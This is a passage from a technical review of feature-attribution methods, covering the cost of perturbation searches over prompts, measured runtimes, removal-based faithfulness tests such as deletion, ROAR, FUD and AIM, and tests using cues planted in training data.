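The full search needs about 1,500 times as many responses as the single test. The stricter threshold triples the number needed per condition, and the rest of the increase comes from having more conditions. Stopping the search at 30 responses per condition would cut the total by three quarters, but the search would lose most of its power. At that size, a test of one named edit would detect the rise from 20% to 50% about 69% of the time, while a search over 1,000 candidates with the Bonferroni correction would detect it only about 4% of the time.

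A rise of 30 percentage points is also a large effect for one token. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes 294 responses per condition when testing one candidate, and 898 per condition for each candidate when testing 1,000. Less strict corrections require fewer responses but allow some false positives onto the final list.

Confirming a single candidate takes little computation only if the experimenter chooses it before looking at the responses used to test it. If an experimenter tries 1,000 removals, picks the one with the biggest effect and reports it as a single test, the 5% threshold no longer limits the false-positive rate to 5%. Testing that removal on fresh responses solves the problem. Similarly, an experimenter can use the threshold for ten tests on a shortlist of ten if the shortlist came from a gradient or from separate data.

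### Choosing what to change

The calculations so far treat each token as one candidate, but the cause may be a phrase or the style or tone of the whole prompt. Testing every phrase of up to five tokens in a 1,000-token prompt would take 4,990 removals, which is still possible, but nobody can list every style or tone that a prompt might have. If a model agrees with users who write politely, deleting any one polite word leaves the prompt polite, so the experiment doesn't reveal the cause. The experimenter has to think of politeness first and then rewrite the whole prompt to test it.

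Important combinations of words are also hard to find. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) discusses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, which could suggest that the model treats "fails" as praise. But the two words matter as a double negative, and masking "never" alone changes the model's prediction from positive to negative.

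*XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024; method later renamed JoPA) gives an example of redundancy. In the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", removing "doctor" or "patient" alone changes the response little, because the model can infer the missing word from the other. Removing one word at a time therefore ranks "his" as the most important word.

### Cheaper searches and what they assume

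Several methods speed up perturbation searches by making assumptions about how the important parts of a prompt are structured. The simplest assumption is that few tokens matter. Leap, an AI interpretability company, makes this assumption in PIZZA, an open-source library that scores prompt tokens without access to a model's weights. PIZZA can remove tokens one at a time, but it also offers hierarchical perturbation, which starts by perturbing large overlapping chunks of the prompt. This method then discards chunks that score below a threshold, splits the rest into smaller chunks and repeats the process.

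Suppose that only one of 1,000 tokens matters and that each chunk splits into two halves without overlap. Ten rounds of halving, with two runs each, can isolate the token, so the search needs 20 runs plus one on the original prompt. With ten important tokens scattered through the prompt, it could need about 150. If every token matters, the method discards nothing and testing the large chunks only adds runs. Leap puts the worst case at four or more times as many runs as tokens.

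Hierarchical perturbation can also miss important words. If "doctor" and "patient" are in different chunks, removing either chunk may have little effect, and the search could discard both. If two words with opposite effects are in the same chunk, their effects could cancel out.

Leap demonstrated PIZZA on a short puzzle. Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", John enters the room, and the model GPT-3.5 has to say in one word what John thinks is in the box. GPT-3.5 answered incorrectly. "Apple" had the highest score, 0.36, but "word", from the instruction to answer in one word, was close behind at 0.31, while each piece of the label had only 0.09. Leap changed the instruction and got a better answer. Leap used perturbation both to form the hypothesis and to test it, which was practical because the prompt had only about 40 tokens. However, one better answer is weak evidence, since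 the model might have answered differently on a second try even with the original instruction.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a method that divides text into sentences, phrases and words instead of arbitrary chunks. It scores whole sentences first, then phrases or words within the few highest-scoring sentences. If a 1,000-token prompt has 40 sentences of 25 tokens, removing each sentence and then each token in the top three takes 40 + 75 + 1 = 116 runs. This works if the important words are in sentences that score highly as a whole. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used MExGen on three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights and examined only the top sentence in detail. That takes even fewer runs, but if the answer also depends on a second sentence, it cannot identify which words in that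 sentence matter.

MExGen also handles models that return only text. It measures how similar each new response is to the original and explains that similarity score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with a SHAP implementation for text that was allowed at least as many model runs. They removed up to 20% of the input, following each method's ranking, and measured how much the output changed. For DistilBart, a small summarisation model, the versions of MExGen scored between 14.1 and 14.7 on one news dataset, against 10.7 for SHAP. For the much larger Flan-UL2, the version that removes one unit at a time scored 18.4, below SHAP's 20.0, while the two more elaborate versions scored about 21. Working from sentences down to phrases takes fewer model runs, but it did not always produce a better ranking than SHAP.

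JoPA searches directly for the combination of k tokens whose joint removal most lowers the probability of the original response, where the user chooses k. It first computes one gradient and masks the k tokens with the largest slopes. It then repeatedly swaps a masked token for an unmasked one, choosing tokens with larger slopes more often, and keeps a swap only if the probability falls further. The search needs one gradient and a fixed number of forward passes, however long the prompt is.

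The search assumes that k is about right and that the gradient gives a useful starting point. Chang and colleagues tested the second assumption by replacing the gradient with random choices. The search started from a worse set of tokens and ended with a worse one. JoPA is therefore a perturbation method that uses a gradient for screening, so it needs the model's weights.

With k = 3, Chang and colleagues divided the probability that the language model LLaMA-2 assigned to its original response after removal by the probability before. On a set of news articles, the ratio was 0.604 for tokens chosen by JoPA, 0.817 for integrated gradients and 0.910 for single removal. Random tokens gave 0.944, so single removal did little better than chance. The comparison favours JoPA because JoPA searches for tokens that lower this same probability. On another model, Vicuna, single removal did almost as well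 as JoPA (0.376 against 0.317), so redundancy between words does not always hurt single removal this much.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX: searching for combinations

SPEX can find combinations without the user choosing their size exactly. It writes the model's output as a sum over sets of tokens:

$$f(M) = \sum_T (-1)^{|M \cap T|}\,F(T)$$

Here M is the set of masked tokens, f(M) is the output with those tokens masked, and |M ∩ T| is the number of tokens in the set T that are masked. Each coefficient F(T) measures how much the output depends on whether that number is odd or even. Any function of the masks can be written in this form, but in general it needs 2ⁿ coefficients for n tokens.

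For the redundant pair from the previous section, the output is 1 if either word is present and 0 if both are masked. Solving for the coefficients gives ¾ for the empty set, ¼ for each word and −¼ for the pair. Removing one word at a time gives both words a score of zero, but the coefficients show that each word matters and that the two interact.

Kang and colleagues assume that only a few coefficients are large and that each of these involves only a few tokens, usually fewer than five. They choose the masks using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. Each large coefficient then produces a recognisable pattern of sign changes across the runs, and a decoding algorithm uses this pattern to identify its tokens. The method handles about 1,000 inputs, while earlier methods that list every combination handle about 20.

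*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find combinations of up to five tokens in an input of 100. That is far fewer than the number of sets of exactly five tokens in such an input, about 75 million, but still about 200 times as many runs as removing each token once.

ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs by a further factor of about ten. It also assumes that important combinations are hierarchical, meaning that if three words matter together, smaller groups of those words usually matter too. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They removed one member at a time from each important combination and found that, on average, the smaller set was also important in more than 80% of cases. ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs, trains a collection of decision trees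 to predict the outputs, and extracts the important combinations from the trees.

Fitting the trees takes time, so the actual speed-up over SPEX was about threefold for a small text model and fivefold for a larger image-and-text model. ProxySPEX also performed poorly in simulations where five features mattered together but no smaller group did. The number of runs still grows with the input length n. The experiments used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs, which would be about 20,000 to 80,000 for 1,000 tokens.

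The same calculation applies to searches inside a network. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that a full sweep of one translation model's attention heads requires 133,400 evaluations.

### Measured runtimes

Runtimes depend on hardware and software as well as the number of runs, but recent measurements show the same general pattern. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports runtimes for several methods on film reviews with the language model Llama-3.1-8B. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) reports them for several methods with the image classifier ViT-B/16.

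| Method | How it works | Seconds per review | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Gradient | – | 0.014 |
| Gradient times input | Gradient | 0.63 | – |
| Integrated gradients | Repeated gradients | 6.45 | 0.251 |
| ViT-CX | Masks image patches | – | 0.860 |
| TIS | Removes sets of patches | – | 1.167 |
| ReAGent | Replaces words with plausible alternatives | 17.5 | – |
| MDA | Searches for the best ranking for each image | – | 13.6 |
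| Value Zeroing | Sets token representations to zero | 45.2 | – |

On the film reviews, Value Zeroing took about 70 times as long as gradient times input. Slower methods did not always give better explanations. Huang and Chan also deleted words in the order of each ranking and recorded how often the model's answer changed, averaging over three datasets. Value Zeroing scored highest, at 0.286, and gradient times input scored 0.265. ReAGent took nearly 28 times as long as gradient times input but scored only 0.237, little better than the 0.231 for random rankings.

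The gap is even larger for JoPA, which took about 15 seconds per prompt on LLaMA-2, while the single-removal method in Captum, a widely used software library, took between 1,170 and 1,807 seconds. Both are perturbation methods, so the choice of search method can matter as much as the choice between gradients and perturbations.

Schinagl and colleagues avoid a new search for each image by training a second network to produce the explanations. This network learns to rank image regions so that removing the highest-ranked ones changes the classifier's output as fast as possible. Once trained, it explains an image in 0.016 seconds, about as fast as Grad-CAM. On ViT-B/16, its rankings did slightly better than those of TIS when regions were deleted and slightly worse when they were restored. However, each new classifier needs its own explainer, and training one requires suitable images and the classifier's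 weights. The method makes sense for someone explaining many thousands of predictions from one model.

### Where the gradient's advantage runs out

A backward pass needs more memory than an ordinary run because the software has to keep intermediate results from every layer until the pass returns to them. Pramanik and colleagues measured a peak of 53.2 gigabytes for their more elaborate, curvature-based gradient method on GPT-J, whose 6 billion weights occupy about 12 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision. Approximating the curvature and processing the text in shorter windows reduced the peak to 31.7 gigabytes. A plain gradient needs less memory than this, but on a long prompt it may still not fit on hardware that can easily run the model.

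Backpropagation is efficient when there are many inputs and one output. With many outputs, it needs a separate backward pass for each, whereas a single perturbed run shows how all of them change. This may explain why gradient times input took so long in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025), which relates language models to recordings of brain activity. It took about 1,890 hours of computing even though the models were small, compared with about 40 hours for next-word prediction attribution.

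Sampled behaviour raises another difficulty. A gradient can show which tokens affect the probability of one particular refusal, word for word, but an experimenter may want to know what makes the model refuse in general. In principle, one can estimate a gradient for the rate of a behaviour. Let b(y) be 1 if response y shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and let R(x) be the rate for prompt x. Then

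$$\nabla R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\,b(y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

where the average is over responses sampled from the model. With 30 responses and a rate of 20%, only about six responses contribute anything, so the estimate is very noisy. If the behaviour never appears in the sample, the estimate is zero for every token. Editing the prompt can still reveal a cause in that case, because the edit may make the behaviour appear.

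The quality of the ranking matters too. Pramanik and colleagues compared plain gradients with the effects of replacing each token's contribution inside GPT-J, and found a rank correlation of only 0.41. About 35% of the ten highest-ranked tokens had almost no effect. In screening, each of these false positives requires only one more test, so they matter less than false negatives.

A gradient assigns scores to tokens, but a person has to work out what the high-scoring tokens have in common. If "brilliant", "esteemed" and "grateful" all score highly, the person might propose that the model is responding to flattery. Rewriting the prompt without flattery tests that one idea, and 78 responses are enough to detect an effect as large as a drop from 50% to 20%.

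## Does removing the highlighted parts show that an explanation is right?

If "astonishing" mattered most to the film classifier, deleting it should usually lower the score for "positive" more than deleting any other word. A removal test extends this check to a whole ranking. It deletes parts of the input in the order the explanation ranks them and tracks the model's output. This is the most common test of faithfulness and an example of perturbation used for confirmation. Its main weakness is that the result depends on what replaces the deleted parts.

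### Running the test

The basic version, called deletion, has five steps:

1. Rank the parts of the input by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked part with a reference value, run the model and record the output.
3. Replace the next part as well, and continue until nothing of the original input is left.
4. Plot the output against the fraction deleted and compute the area under the curve.
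5. Do the same with random rankings and compare the areas.

When the most important parts are deleted first, a good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Deleting the least important parts first should instead keep the output high for as long as possible, so a larger area is better.

Suppose a classifier gives a five-word review a 0.95 probability of being positive and a blank text 0.20. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the five words add 0.35, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 to the probability, whatever the other words are. Suppose also that an explanation ranks the words in that order.

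| Words deleted | Most important first | Least important first | Average over random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Area under the curve | 0.425 | 0.725 | 0.575 |

Each step covers a fifth of the review, so the area is 0.2 times the sum of the five averages of neighbouring outputs. For the first column, that is 0.2 × (0.775 + 0.50 + 0.35 + 0.275 + 0.225) = 0.425. The random column is needed for comparison because deleting almost anything eventually lowers the output. An area of 0.425 is good here only because random orders average 0.575.

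Insertion starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the most important parts first, so the output should rise quickly and a larger area under the curve is better. If insertion and deletion use the same replacement, insertion produces the same inputs as deleting the least important parts first, but in reverse order. Its area in the example is therefore 0.725. For the same reason, random rankings should get the same average area on both tests. If they don't, the tests probably used different replacements.

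Tests on text often use two simpler measures, which the 2020 benchmark ERASER made standard. Let r be the set of top-ranked words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r \text{ alone})$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the top words lowers the output a lot, and low sufficiency, because the top words alone nearly preserve the output. (Some authors rescale sufficiency so that higher is better.) If r is the top two words in the example, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. The two measures can disagree when two words are redundant, because one of them can be enough on its own even though deleting it changes nothing.

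### Two studies with opposite results

In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs. They explained its answers with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant that gives more compact maps. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) uses a similar network to recognise plant diseases. Both studies ran deletion and insertion on 200 test images.

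| Images | Test | The two gradient-based maps | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.081 and 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Hand signs | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.888 and 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Plant diseases | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.356 and 0.340 | 0.225 |
| Plant diseases | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.932 and 0.925 | 0.902 |

For hand signs, both maps beat the random ranking on both tests, and Grad-CAM scored better on each. For plant diseases, both maps did worse than the random ranking on deletion but narrowly beat it on insertion.

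Mandal and colleagues attribute the deletion result to how much of the picture the leaf fills. Signs of disease are spread across the leaf, so the network can still recognise the disease after one compact region is deleted. A hand takes up much less of the picture, and deleting it removes most of the evidence.

This explains why the maps might do no better than a random ranking, but not why they did clearly worse. The shape of the deleted areas probably contributed. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse heat map, so the test deletes whole patches, while a random ranking deletes scattered pixels and damages the texture of the entire leaf. Scattered deletions look like noise, which sharply reduces the plant network's accuracy. When Mandal and colleagues added noise to the test images, accuracy fell to 67% at the third of five levels and 20% at the fifth, whereas blurring left it above 90% up to the fourth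 level. A fairer control would delete random patches of the same size and shape as the highlighted ones.

The random rankings also scored 0.225 on deletion and 0.902 on insertion. The two scores should have been equal if both tests had replaced pixels in the same way. Mandal and colleagues describe a blurred baseline, but the two tests probably used different replacements. Insertion often starts from a blurred image, while deletion often uses black or an average colour. If the replacements did differ, that could account for some of the disagreement between the two tests.

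Mandal and colleagues conclude that insertion is the more informative test for pictures dominated by a leaf. That may be true, but they drew this conclusion after seeing both results, and the maps' lead on insertion was at most 0.03. The evidence would be stronger if they had chosen the test in advance.

### Deletion creates unfamiliar inputs

The most common objection to removal tests is that deleting parts of an input creates out-of-distribution inputs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, give the example of a network that distinguishes black cats from white cats. Painting part of a black cat black does not remove the evidence that the cat is black, and could strengthen it. A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is also unlike anything in the training data. If the network's confidence falls, the test cannot show whether the cause is the loss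 of important pixels or the strangeness of the picture.

Zhu and colleagues measured this strangeness with a detector of out-of-distribution images. They scored the detector by how often it rated an altered image as stranger than an ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the image network ResNet-50, it scored 0.90 on images from deletion and insertion tests. Zhu and colleagues also measured how steadily the network's confidence fell during deletion, on a scale where 1 means that every deletion lowered it and 0 means no trend. Integrated gradients scored only 0.22, so deleting the pixels it marked as important often raised the network's confidence.

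Comparing with random rankings removes part of the problem, because random deletions also create strange images. But the plant study suggests that one set of deletions can make an image stranger than another set of the same size. Researchers have therefore tried to make the altered images less unusual for the network, either by changing the network or by changing what replaces the deleted pixels.

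### Retraining the network: ROAR

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Deleted pixels are no longer unfamiliar because the new network was trained on images with deleted pixels. If accuracy falls sharply, the deleted pixels contained information that the remaining pixels could not replace. Several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings on this test.

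Retraining takes a lot of computation. Comparing 11 attribution methods at nine levels of deletion would require training 99 networks, not counting random controls or repeated runs.

ROAR also tests a new network instead of the one that the explanation was about. Suppose a network recognises a dog breed only by its collar, and an explanation correctly highlights the collar. Once the collars are removed, the new network can learn to recognise the breed by its face, so accuracy stays high and the correct explanation gets a poor score. Accuracy can also stay high because the shape of the deleted area reveals the class. If an explanation always highlights the outline of a bird, the new network can learn to recognise birds by the shape of the hole.

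F-Fidelity, a later method, fine-tunes the network on randomly masked inputs, so one round of training can be used to test every explanation. This takes less compute, but it still tests a modified network and requires access to the weights.

### More realistic replacements: ROAD and FUD

ROAD keeps the original network and fills each deleted pixel using its neighbours, plus a little noise. This takes little computation, but it can leave information behind. If the deleted pixels are in the middle of a brown dog, ROAD will fill the gap with brown. In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) warn that interpolation can then make a test look consistent because much of the evidence survives.

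Zhu and colleagues' own method, FUD, fills the gaps with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into realistic images step by step. FUD first fills the deleted pixels with noise. In outline, each step then changes the image x as follows:

$$x \leftarrow x + c\,\big[\nabla_x \log P(x) - \nabla_x \log P(y \mid x)\big] + \text{noise}$$

Here c is the step size, P(x) describes how plausible the image is, and P(y | x) is the classifier's probability for its original answer y. The first gradient makes the image more realistic. The second is subtracted, which makes the diffusion model less likely to add new evidence for y. FUD uses the second gradient only in the last 5% of steps, because the classifier's gradients are not very informative while the image is mostly noise. After every step, it resets the kept pixels to their original values.

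FUD deletes the least important pixels first, so the classifier's confidence should stay high if the explanation is good. The curve for integrated gradients became much steadier, rising from 0.22 to 0.69 on the scale described above. For ResNet-50, the detector's score fell to 0.69 with FUD, compared with 0.71 with the simpler method, ROAD, so FUD's advantage was small. The difference was larger for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which scored 0.65 with FUD and 0.76 with ROAD.

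A good replacement has to be realistic and uninformative about the deleted pixels. Realism is easier to measure, but a low detector score does not show that the replacement removed the right information. An unchanged photograph would get the ideal score of 0.5 because nothing would have been removed.

FUD takes about four seconds to test one explanation of one image with the 100 steps that Zhu and colleagues used, so testing 11 methods on 1,000 images would take about 12 hours. Filling with zeros takes almost no time. FUD also needs a diffusion model trained on similar images. Because the second gradient is designed to work against the classifier's answer, it could act partly as an attack on the classifier. Keeping only unimportant pixels would amplify this effect, which is partly why Zhu and colleagues test only what happens when the important pixels stay.

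FUD changed the order of the 11 attribution methods considerably. The table shows where three of them ranked. ISA and BIG are more elaborate gradient-based methods. BIG is a version of integrated gradients that starts its path from an input where the classifier's prediction changes.

| Method | Rank on insertion | Rank on deletion | Rank on FUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| BIG | 5 | 9 | 1 |
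| Integrated gradients | 7 | 2 | 3 |

Zhu and colleagues consider FUD's ranking the most reliable because FUD produces more realistic images and smoother curves. Both are reasonable grounds for preferring it, but neither shows that BIG identifies what the classifier uses. To show that, researchers would need a network for which they already know the right explanation.

### Adversarial replacements: AIM

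AIM takes its replacement values from an adversarial copy of the input. To make the copy, it moves every feature a small amount in the direction that increases the network's error, according to the gradient, and repeats this ten times within a fixed limit. Hsieh and colleagues set the limit so that replacing the whole input reduces accuracy to about chance. With M equal to 1 for deleted features and 0 for the others, the test input is

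$$x' = (1 - M)\odot x + M \odot x^{\text{adv}}$$

where ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature. The altered input stays numerically close to the original, so it has no black holes or blurred patches. The extra computation is one adversarial copy per input.

However, an adversarial value actively misleads the network instead of only removing a feature's information. The test therefore measures how vulnerable the network is to an attack on that feature, which may differ from how much the feature contributed to the original output. In the terms of Section 2, AIM seems closer to a test of sensitivity than of contribution.

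Hsieh and colleagues compared AIM with filling in zeros and with an extended version of ROAD. They used photographs, medical images, sounds, and electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The table shows which attribution method came out most faithful in each test. "Absolute" means the method ignored whether a score was positive or negative.

| Input | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
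|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Sound, as a waveform | Gradient (absolute) | Integrated gradients (absolute) | Integrated gradients (absolute) |
| Sound, as a spectrogram | SmoothGrad (absolute) | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG, by electrode | SmoothGrad squared | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
| EEG, by time | SmoothGrad squared | Gradient times input (absolute) | Integrated gradients |
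| EEG, by frequency | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

AIM's top method differed from those of the other two tests in every row. For spectrograms, which show how the frequencies in a sound change over time, AIM ranked the other tests' top methods among the least faithful. For sound and EEG, its top method was always a plain or smoothed gradient, which measures sensitivity, rather than integrated gradients or gradient times input, which measure contribution. We would expect this if AIM mainly tests sensitivity, but six rows are too few to establish that.

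Part of Hsieh and colleagues' evidence that AIM is less biased comes from random rankings, and this part is weak. They measured the gap between deleting the "most important" features first and deleting the "least important" first, and found that it was generally closest to zero under AIM. But if a ranking is truly random, its first k features and last k features are equally likely to be any set of k features, so the expected gap is zero under every replacement, biased or not. The gaps they measured probably reflect limited sampling. Their formula also divides by the total loss of accuracy, which magnifies chance differences when a replacement leaves a lot of information behind.

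They also checked whether the two orders of deletion ranked the attribution methods similarly. AIM was the most consistent in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, network and type of feature. They acknowledge that consistency doesn't show that a test is correct.

### A medical example: breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They ran the deletion test with four ways of replacing the deleted patches. Three filled the patches with a fixed brightness, and the fourth, attention masking, prevented the transformer from using the deleted patches. The table shows the scores for a random ranking and for the two best methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights.

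| Replacement | Random ranking | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The best explanations did about as well as a random ranking when patches were replaced with black, but much better than random with attention masking. Someone who tried only black patches would therefore conclude that no explanation was any good. Grad-CAM's score hardly changed between replacements, so most of the difference came from a change in the random ranking's score. The "black" value was darker than anything in the test scans, so a few such patches anywhere probably disrupted the network.

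The study by Poolpol and colleagues does not show that either of the two best methods is better than the other, because their confidence intervals overlap in every row. The paper emphasises that the order of the two methods also depended on the replacement, but this is true only of their averages. The gap between both methods and the random ranking is much clearer.

They recommend attention masking for transformers because it removes a patch from the computation without assigning it a new brightness. It also passes the check described earlier, since the random ranking scored 0.512 on deletion and 0.505 on insertion. But it works only for networks that process an input as separate patches or tokens, and it requires access to the network's internals. A network trained only on complete scans may also behave unusually when patches are missing.

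For a fair comparison, the methods must also explain the same thing. Grad-CAM explains the score for one chosen class, while ordinary attention maps do not refer to any class. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the attention map from the last layer scored 0.407 (lower is better). When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its score worsened to 0.475, which was worse than the attention map's. At least part of Grad-CAM's original lead therefore came from explaining a particular class. The network classified only 57% of the scans correctly, and the study covered one task, so the methods may rank differently elsewhere.

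### What random rankings reveal in tests on text

ICE, the test by Basu and Chakraborty from Section 2, includes random rankings in its score. It first measures how much of the prediction the top-ranked tokens preserve on their own. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78. The model's score is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, and 0.50 with an empty text, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the prediction.

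A random set of words might also preserve 79% of the prediction, so ICE draws 50 random sets with the same number of tokens and counts how many preserve less. The chosen words beat 46 of the 50 sets, a win rate of 92%. An explanation no better than chance would have a win rate of about 50%.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient explanations on seven language models and four English datasets, for a total of 56 configurations. When they deleted the other tokens, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56. Fourteen of those 18 used gradients, which is half of all the gradient configurations. The gradient explanations often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

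Most of these failures were small, and only two win rates were below 40%. With 500 examples per dataset, chance alone could move a win rate by one or two points, so several of the win rates just under 50% could be due to chance, but 42% is probably a real shortfall. Many of the explanations were therefore no better than random, and some were worse. That is still a serious problem for screening, because a shortlist from such a ranking would contain no more of the important words than a random shortlist.

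Whether tokens were deleted or replaced could change which explanation won. On the sentence task in Section 2, Llama-3.2's attention was slightly ahead of gradients when tokens were deleted but far behind when they were replaced. Replacing tokens instead of deleting them roughly halved attention's win rate, while the win rate for gradients hardly changed, at 83.7% and 83.4%.

Huang and Chan found that a test's result can also depend on how many words it keeps. They examined two earlier measures that treat each attribution score as the probability of keeping a word, or of removing it. This avoids a sharp cutoff between important and unimportant words, but the test then keeps more words for a method that gives higher scores overall. On film reviews, it kept about 80 words on average with random scores and between 8 and 21 with six established methods. The random scores did better on sufficiency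 (0.132, against 0.089 for the best of the six methods) because they left more of the review in place.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have an average of 0.5. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the average to about 0.36 but keeps the scores in the same order. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. They repeat the comparison for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

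After this correction, which equalised the number of words, random scores came last for sufficiency on both language models, Llama and Mistral. They did better on comprehensiveness, still beating three established methods on Llama.

Huang and Chan also introduced Grad-ELLM, a method that combines gradients with attention. It had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but on Llama this lead came from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions whose scores were several times larger than those on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average is 0.550, behind 0.568 for Value Zeroing, 0.567 for attention and 0.552 for DeepLIFT. Huang and Chan acknowledge that Grad-ELLM may suit their measure better than it suits ordinary deletion and insertion, because it spreads its scores over many words.

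### When the explanation and the test use the same operation

A perturbation-based explanation has an advantage in a perturbation test because the test partly repeats the calculation that produced the explanation. For example, in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of explaining why an image segmentation network, which labels every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, recognised an object.

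Two of the methods use gradients, with one averaging the slopes over the image, as Grad-CAM does, and the other keeping a separate slope for each position. Region intervention divides the image into a 14-by-14 grid, masks one cell at a time and measures how far the network's confidence in the object falls. Dual-Evidence Attribution (DEA) combines the position-by-position gradient map, A_g, with the region-intervention map, A_r:

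$$A = \alpha A_g(1 + \beta A_r) + (1-\alpha)A_r$$

With the paper's settings of α = 0.65 and β = 0.35, a pixel that scores 0.8 on both maps gets a combined score of 0.95. A pixel that scores 0.8 only on the gradient map gets 0.52, and one that scores 0.8 only on the intervention map gets 0.28. The formula thus gives extra weight to pixels on which the two maps agree.

Sakib and colleagues then masked the top-ranked 20% of pixels within each object and measured how far the same confidence fell. Region intervention did best, followed by DEA and then the gradient maps. In all 17 runs, DEA beat the gradient map it builds on. But on insertion, where higher scores are better, region intervention came last on both datasets. It scored 0.097 and 0.031, against 0.281 and 0.123 for the averaged gradient map.

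Sakib and colleagues suggest that insertion favours broader maps, which may explain part of the reversal. But region intervention scores each cell by how far masking it lowers confidence, and the first test measures the same effect by masking pixels, so region intervention was likely to score best on that test whether or not masking reveals how the network normally recognises objects. The same applies to part of DEA's improvement over gradients, since DEA includes the masking results.

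Ordinary occlusion gives the highest score to whichever part causes the biggest fall in the network's output when removed on its own. If a deletion test uses the same parts and the same replacement, no other ranking can cause a bigger fall at the first step. This is true even if the fall happens only because the replacement disrupts the network. For example, if a grey square lowers the output most when it covers a patch of sky, occlusion will rank the sky first, and deletion with grey squares will appear to confirm that ranking. Later steps are less predictable because the parts can interact.

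Methods that search for the best ranking, such as JoPA in Section 3, have an even larger advantage when the test measures the same fall they search for. AIM and FUD use the classifier's own gradients to create replacement values, which can give gradient-based explanations a similar advantage.

This circularity matters less if the question is about the removal itself. Someone who wants to know which sentences could be cut from a prompt without changing the answer can delete them and check whether the answer changes. The circularity is more of a problem when the question is what the model relied on when it processed the whole prompt, because the removal may have changed how the model computes its answer.

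Calculating a plain gradient doesn't involve deleting anything, so a deletion test checks its ranking with a different operation. If the ranking clearly beats random rankings on that test, the two operations agree. A ranking produced by deletion needs to be tested with a different replacement for the deleted parts, or on a model for which the right explanation is known in advance.

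## Do explanations find a cue that was planted in the training data?

Suppose a network learns to detect cancer from X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The centre's images include many more cancer cases, and all of the centre's images have a small timestamp in the corner. The network could reach high accuracy by using the timestamp, the medical signs or both. If an explanation highlights a tumour but not the timestamp, nobody knows whether the explanation is correct or has missed what the network relied on. An investigator who suspected the timestamp could erase it and see whether the output changed, but explanations are most useful for finding cues that nobody suspected.

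In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) alter the training data so that a network can reach high accuracy only by using a cue they added. They then check whether explanations point to that cue.

### Making the cue necessary

For two classes, the procedure has four steps:

1. Reassign the labels. Each example keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other label.
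2. Add a cue that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every positive image.
3. Train a network on the altered data.
4. Check that its accuracy on altered test images is above max(r, 1 − r), the highest expected accuracy without the cue.

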